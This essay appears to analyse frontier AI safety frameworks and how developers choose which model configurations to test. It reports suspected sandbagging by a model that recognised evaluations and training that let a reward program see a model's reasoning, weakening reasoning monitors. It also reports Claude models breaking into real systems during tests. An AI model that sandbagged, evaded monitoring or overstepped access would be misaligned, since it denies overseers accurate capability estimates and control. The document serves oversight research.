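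Anthropic has repeatedly revised its voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* since 2023, and the July 2026 text is version 3.4. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds, "High" and the more serious "Critical", in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" in similar areas. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it.

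The table uses the April 2025 text of OpenAI's framework, the September 2025 text of Google DeepMind's and the July 2025 text of the Code.

| Document | What to test | Strength of elicitation | Margin for later improvement | What triggers a new assessment | When earlier results may stand in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | All released models, and unreleased ones that add significant risk | No standard | None stated | Every 3 to 6 months, or a significantly more capable model | Similar models can share an analysis if Anthropic justifies the grouping |
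| OpenAI's framework | A version that almost never refuses, at its most capable settings | Best available scaffolds, plus fine-tuning if the weights will be public | No figure, but OpenAI treats every result as a lower bound | A new frontier model, a much stronger agent, or a significant change in how people can use a model | Small updates and distilled versions, unless capability jumps unexpectedly |
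| Google DeepMind's framework | The model with suitable scaffolding | Additions likely to appear in real systems | An alert threshold that should trip before the critical level | First outside release, then any material gain in performance | Later versions without such a gain |
| EU Code | The model as people are expected to use it, with a low-safeguard version available to testers | State of the art, matching what realistic attackers could do | Required, but the developer chooses the size | A material change, including new tools or more computing per answer; otherwise six-monthly for top models | A model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed |
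| SB 53 | Whatever the developer's framework names | Whatever the framework names | None stated | A new or substantially modified frontier model needs a new public report | No rule |

OpenAI's wording comes closest to a search for S(b), the best score an attacker could reach. It covers refusals, settings and scaffolds, and ties fine-tuning to the access outsiders will have. OpenAI also accepts that a single round of elicitation gives only a lower bound, but it doesn't specify how many points below "High" a score must be to allow for this.

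The EU Code is stricter about margins, requiring the developer to allow for both under-elicitation and improvements after the test. Its elicitation rule requires testers only to match realistic attackers, so a developer can leave out a set-up that no plausible attacker could build. This is sound as long as the developer is right about who the attackers are.

In its rules for regular Risk Reports, Anthropic promises capability and alignment tests of every covered model but doesn't specify which configuration to test. Its recommendations for the whole industry are more specific. At the lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, a developer should argue that neither use of its products nor theft of its weights will make catastrophe significantly more likely. At the threshold for automated research, it should also account for insiders, whose tools are less restricted than the public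 ones, and for people who modify the model. Tests of the public chatbot alone couldn't support those arguments. However, Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations regardless of what its competitors do.

### When one model can stand in for another

The Code's "similarly safe or safer" rule is the most explicit attempt to define when a test result carries over. The developer needs a reference model that it has already assessed fully, or that was on the market before the Code. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on any relevant lightweight benchmark, apart from negligible error. It must also have no known differences in design, abilities, tools or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk.

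This rule is sensible because it applies a stronger model's results to a weaker one, but it can be hard to tell which model is stronger. On CORE-Bench, the scaffold determined whether Claude Opus 4.1 or Opus 4.5 scored higher, so a developer that used the wrong scaffold could have excused the stronger model from a full assessment. The condition about known differences might have prevented the mistake, but only if somebody at the company already suspected that the scaffold mattered.

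Anthropic's first Risk Report, in February 2026, grouped models by their safeguards. For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic discussed Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model under enhanced protections, and Claude Sonnet 4, its most capable under basic ones. This is a good way to reduce the work of assessing capability, because if the strongest model in each group is safe enough, weaker models behind the same protections should be too.

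The same shortcut doesn't work for misaligned behaviour, since a weaker model can be worse behaved. Anthropic therefore also briefly assessed two variants, Opus 4.6 with reduced refusals and a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for government customers. Anthropic's August report featured both Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2", because Model 2 was slightly more capable overall but less capable in some areas, so neither could stand in for the other on every test.

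### From fixed intervals to overall judgement

Under its original 2023 policy, Anthropic would test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that also counts better training methods, and at least every three months. It aimed to set warning signs that would appear about a sixfold increase before the dangerous level. A model that narrowly passed one test would then be tested again after at most a fourfold increase, leaving a margin before the dangerous level.

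That sixfold margin was clear but perhaps too small. Some of the enhancements Davidson and colleagues surveyed would have used it up at once if someone had discovered them between tests.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) called for a comprehensive assessment once a model's effective compute had increased fourfold or six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. This doubled the earlier interval for elicitation improvements. The policy was still a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Its AI Safety Levels tied specific protections to a yes-or-no decision about each threshold.

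Under Version 3, adopted in February 2026, Anthropic still has to say whether a model has crossed a threshold, but it now gives an overall assessment of the risk after safeguards. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Between reports, it must analyse a newly released model if it judges that model "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. For a model used only inside the company, it must do so if it decides that the model significantly increases the risk of misalignment or automated research, and it has 30 days from that decision to publish.

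An overall assessment helps a company that sells the same weights with different safeguards, because it can take account of the classifiers and of who has access, whereas a yes-or-no capability level treats Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 alike. Covering internal models also closes a gap. METR argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before release, and employees often use a new model in a less restricted configuration than any customer will get.

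The new triggers also have a gap, because they respond to new models but not to new ways of using old ones. Suppose an outside group publishes a scaffold that doubles what a year-old Claude model can do. Under version 2.2, that would have counted towards the six months of accumulated improvement. Under version 3.4, it doesn't trigger an analysis between reports, although Anthropic could consider it in the next report. OpenAI's framework is better here, since a significant new feature can invalidate an earlier assessment, but it too covers only changes that OpenAI makes itself.

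Google DeepMind also dropped its numerical testing intervals. Its 2024 framework set a goal of testing at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The 2025 version leaves the company to judge whether a gain is material.

Anthropic gives two reasons for the change. One is that if it paused and others did not, developers with weaker protections could set the pace. The other is that it can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. The second reason is persuasive for question sets, since models soon reach the top score. It is less persuasive for retesting, because a company can promise to test every six months without knowing which tests it will use.

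Critics think the flexibility goes too far. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi describes flexibility as the policy's fundamental design principle and sees the policy as more a plan of action than a set of commitments. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that Anthropic had abandoned its promise to slow down or stop if it could not provide assurance about the risks. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary flexibility.

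A framework's wording matters more now that SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. California can enforce a promise to test a helpful-only version in the best available scaffold, but a promise of "appropriate evaluations" commits a company to very little. Anthropic keeps its voluntary policy separate from a Frontier Compliance Framework written for legal purposes, and Calvin complained that the second document has no binding provisions on internal use. The law gives every developer a reason to put its most demanding promises in a document other than the one that binds it.

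### A precautionary verdict on an agent

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse websites, run terminal commands and carry out long research tasks. It was the first product OpenAI treated as High capability in biology and chemistry. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent met the threshold, which is the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution.

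Three months earlier, OpenAI had judged its o3 model to be below High. It then judged the agent with its tools instead of reusing the verdict on the earlier chat model. Because OpenAI had also trained the model further, the new verdict doesn't show that tools alone raised the agent to High.

OpenAI was right to reason this way. A developer that can't show a model is below a threshold can either keep testing until it can, or act as though the model is above it. The second option makes the choice of configuration much less important, because a better scaffold that OpenAI had missed would have raised the score without changing the decision.

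Precaution also hinders legitimate users. Amodei, defending Anthropic's biological safeguards, said that biologists joke about how restrictive its classifiers are and that competitors advertise their more permissive products. A company that treated every model as dangerous in every area would block a lot of harmless work, and its customers might move to a less careful developer.

### The same weights with more computing

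OpenAI judged GPT-5.5 Pro, released in 2026, largely from its tests of GPT-5.5, a less powerful configuration that uses far less computing power.

Suppose the extra computing allows eight independent attempts at a problem and the model always recognises a correct answer. A success rate of 10 percent per attempt then becomes 57 percent by the pass@k formula. A real system will gain less, because its attempts resemble each other and it sometimes fails to pick the correct one. Testers therefore can't work out the increase from the single-attempt score.

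If GPT-5.5 already counts as High in some area, Pro does too, and running the tests again on Pro would change little. But a verdict that GPT-5.5 is below Critical may not hold for Pro, which might reach that level. OpenAI's own framework calls for testing with the most capable settings, which in this case means Pro.

Pro is expensive to run and shares its training with GPT-5.5, which is a good reason to run fewer tests on it, but not to skip the ones closest to a threshold. In August 2025, Google assessed Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a mode that explores several lines of reasoning in parallel, separately from Gemini 2.5 Pro. It reported that Deep Think had reached the early-warning level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, which it had not reported for 2.5 Pro. Deep Think had some training of its own, so the extra computing may not explain the whole difference, but a developer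 that used 2.5 Pro's results as a proxy for Deep Think's would have missed the warning.

The EU Code would also make the substitution difficult to justify. A version that scores higher on the relevant benchmarks doesn't count as "similarly safe or safer". A developer could instead call it the same model, but the Code still lists a material increase in computing per answer as a reason to update the assessment.

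### Late discoveries about Mythos Preview

Anthropic first assessed a model under version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in April 2026, when it published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview. It released the model only to selected partners because the model was skilled at hacking. This decision did not come from the policy, whose four thresholds cover known and novel chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Amodei later cited the delay as evidence that Anthropic accepts commercial costs for safety, and estimated that the company had probably given up much of a several-month lead. The delay is good evidence of the company's intentions, but Anthropic could have lifted the restriction at any time because no rule required it.

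For automated tests of biological and chemical risk, Anthropic ran several snapshots, including a helpful-only version, and reported the highest score on each test. The highest score is the right one to use when arguing that a model lacks a capability, even if it comes from a version that nobody will sell. Testers gave the model tools and scaffolds, switched on its long reasoning mode, and studied its failures to improve the prompts. They don't mention training it on the dangerous tasks, which OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

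The expert red teaming and the uplift trials took longer, so Anthropic ran them on an earlier helpful-only snapshot. It chose that snapshot partly from the automated scores, and relied on the same kind of score comparison to conclude that the snapshot's dangerous abilities were similar to the released model's. But Anthropic also reported that the model had reached the top of the scale on many of its most objective tests. If two snapshots both score close to 100 percent on a test, their scores don't show which is stronger.

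Anthropic also admitted that, late in the evaluation, it had discovered oversights that put it at risk of underestimating the model's capabilities and overestimating how far it could rely on monitoring the model's written reasoning. It did not identify the oversights in that summary, but the oversights about monitoring probably included a training error it disclosed at about the same time. In about 8 percent of reinforcement learning episodes, the program that assigned rewards had access to the model's reasoning. Training in this way can lead a model to write reasoning that looks good, which makes the reasoning worse evidence of what the model is doing.

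Both kinds of mistake could have affected every snapshot at once. Reporting the best of several scores protects against an unusually weak snapshot, but not against a weak prompt or a bad tool that all the snapshots share. When testers read a model's reasoning to rule out sandbagging, unreliable reasoning also weakens their conclusion about its capabilities. Anthropic said it was not confident that it had found all such problems.

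Employees had been using an early version since 24 February, six weeks before Anthropic published the card. For the first time, the company had held a 24-hour alignment review before allowing widespread internal use. A day is enough to look for frequent misbehaviour, but not to repeat the red teaming that led Anthropic to revert to an earlier snapshot.

The threshold was also in question. At the time, a model reached CB-2, the level for novel weapons, if it could "significantly help" certain well-supported attackers cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Anthropic acknowledged that, on a very literal reading, many models already did this simply by making people more productive. It judged Mythos Preview against a higher standard, roughly equivalent to continuous access to a world-leading expert, and said it would probably revise the text.

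Anthropic had done so by July. Version 3.4 requires that the model be able to replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would otherwise need, which is harder to meet than giving significant help. The requirement for damage is easier to meet, since the damage only has to be comparable to that of COVID-19 or worse. The new wording is clearer and closer to the danger Anthropic worries about. But the company had already applied a similar standard to its own model before the wording changed, so anyone comparing a "below CB-2" result from February with one from September needs to check which definition was in force.

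### GPT-6.2 and the limits of an overall score

In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol together. It judged both to be Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. It judged only Astra to be High in AI self-improvement, making it the first model OpenAI had released to reach that level.

thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, goes through the tests behind that verdict. OpenAI used two initial tests, which asked the models to find out why research experiments had failed and to write faster programs for its chips. Three further tests covered training a small language model more quickly, improving a trained model within a fixed budget, and competing on machine-learning problems. All five are agent tasks close to the work in question.

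By contrast, Sol and Astra scored very close together on OpenAI's general capability index, although several other tests showed substantial differences. If OpenAI had used the index to decide whether one model's results could stand in for the other's, it would probably have given both models the same verdict. Two models can have nearly equal overall scores and still differ in the ability that matters.

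The biology results are harder to interpret. Scores on OpenAI's high-level tests were slightly lower than GPT-6 Astra's. Among outside evaluators, Sequitur Research found large improvements, while SecureBio found some improvements and some declines. thezvi suspects that Astra recognised the tests and effectively held back. This suspicion is reasonable, since OpenAI found more signs that the model recognised when it was being tested. But different questions, prompts and tools could also explain the disagreement, and Sequitur's result shows that at least one group could get better performance. OpenAI already applied its High safeguards, so the disagreement matters mainly for judging whether the model is close to Critical.

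After some of the tests, OpenAI adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests when it found that the models had become easier to jailbreak. It also planned a version with fewer cybersecurity refusals for a small group of separately approved users. A refusal rate measured before the adjustment does not apply to the adjusted models or to the planned version. The capability scores are less affected if they came from a version that almost never refused.

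### What outside reviewers concluded

As models reach the top scores on tests with clear answers, developers rely more on their employees' impressions, especially for automated research, where the most realistic test is the company's own work. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's February finding that the risk from automated research was very low. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (METR, 2026), METR saw five passages that the public could not read, a draft internal review, and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. Even with that access, METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, though it agreed with the conclusion itself, and it asked for better staff surveys.

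The advantage of a staff survey over a benchmark is that it covers the configuration employees actually use. But people are poor judges of how much a tool speeds them up, and employees of an AI company may have reasons to overstate or understate it. Careful sampling and specific questions would reduce these problems, but they wouldn't show what the model could do in a set-up that no employee has tried.

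In October, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed misalignment risk using only the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk from its July models low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on the safeguards or the alignment training. They considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

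If the reviewers are right, the verdict about the models' behaviour depends on the argument that they couldn't carry out a catastrophic plan undetected, whatever they tended to do. That argument requires tests in strong configurations, and it weakens as models improve. Anthropic listed as a limitation of its assessment that its models may have stronger covert abilities than it believes. Jurkovic and colleagues also thought, based on examples withheld from the public version, that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than its published evidence suggested.

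Anthropic has since promised independent evaluators more access, and the reviewers expect future work to be done on different terms. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on extensive private data from Anthropic and gives an idea of what more access can add. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

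A model reaches that threshold if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation. Progress compounds, so doubling its speed squares the yearly gain. In Anthropic's example, a threefold increase in computing and a threefold improvement in algorithms produce a ninefold gain in a normal year. A year at double speed would produce an 81-fold gain.

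METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as concluding that the threshold "has already been crossed". "Plausible" is a safer description, because the central estimate is almost exactly at the threshold and much of the wide range is below it.

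The estimate also depends on which models it includes. Including Anthropic's internal models makes it untenable to argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the rate of progress was otherwise unchanged, an argument that, according to thezvi, someone could make from the public models alone. The latest internal model raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times. A rule covering only released products would have left out the most informative evidence.

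The verdict also affects oversight. Anthropic requires itself to obtain a full outside review only if a Risk Report is significantly redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one it has itself judged to be over this threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* calls this a very high bar. Anthropic gave METR access without being obliged to, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also request a review. But the automatic requirement doesn't apply when a company may be wrong that its model is below a threshold, which is when an outside opinion is most valuable.

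### The case against testing everything

Critics of the developers say that companies don't always test the most capable version, seldom train models on the dangerous tasks, and rely too much on their own staff's judgement. A test in Anthropic's February card for Opus 4.6 illustrates the problem with elicitation. It measured whether the model could choose the best moments for rare harmful actions. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, notes that Anthropic considered the model under-elicited enough to reduce confidence in the result, and had no alternative test. He supported the release but thought the evaluation process was "breaking down". For a test like this, he would assume that future models have the ability. OpenAI took the same precaution with ChatGPT agent.

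Companies can test their strongest models at least some of the time. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents inside companies. This removes one of the largest sources of error, though METR may not have found the best scaffold for each model.

Testing every configuration is impractical. Suppose a developer has three snapshots, each with and without refusal training, and wants to try three scaffolds and three computing budgets. That makes 3 × 2 × 3 × 3, or 54 configurations. METR needs one to two weeks to measure one time horizon, so 54 measurements in a row would take about one to two years. More staff could run some of them at the same time, but there aren't enough weapons experts to repeat a red-teaming exercise 54 times, and a new model would replace the old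 one before they finished.

Developers can reduce the work by running inexpensive automated tests on many configurations and saving the experts for the strongest. Anthropic did something like this when it chose a snapshot of Mythos Preview for red teaming. The method needs automated tests that can still distinguish between strong configurations, and the experts should try at least one that didn't come first, in case the ranking is wrong. Developers should repeat tests most when results are near a threshold, because a model far above or below it would get the same verdict even if its score changed a lot.

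Tests can also cause harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) confirms that the cyber safeguards were off when Claude models broke into real systems during the evaluations described earlier. The search for further cases eventually covered about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. Testing more configurations means isolating and monitoring more runs like these.

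Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic has since made its test environments more secure and temporarily stopped many of the evaluations that give models internet access. That is a sensible response to the incidents, but it widens the gap between the agents that Anthropic tests and those that customers run, many of which are online all day. Anthropic still runs some web-search tests with real-time monitoring. It also advises developers to document their test configurations so that others can reproduce the results. This takes very little effort and would let outsiders see which set-ups a company has left out.
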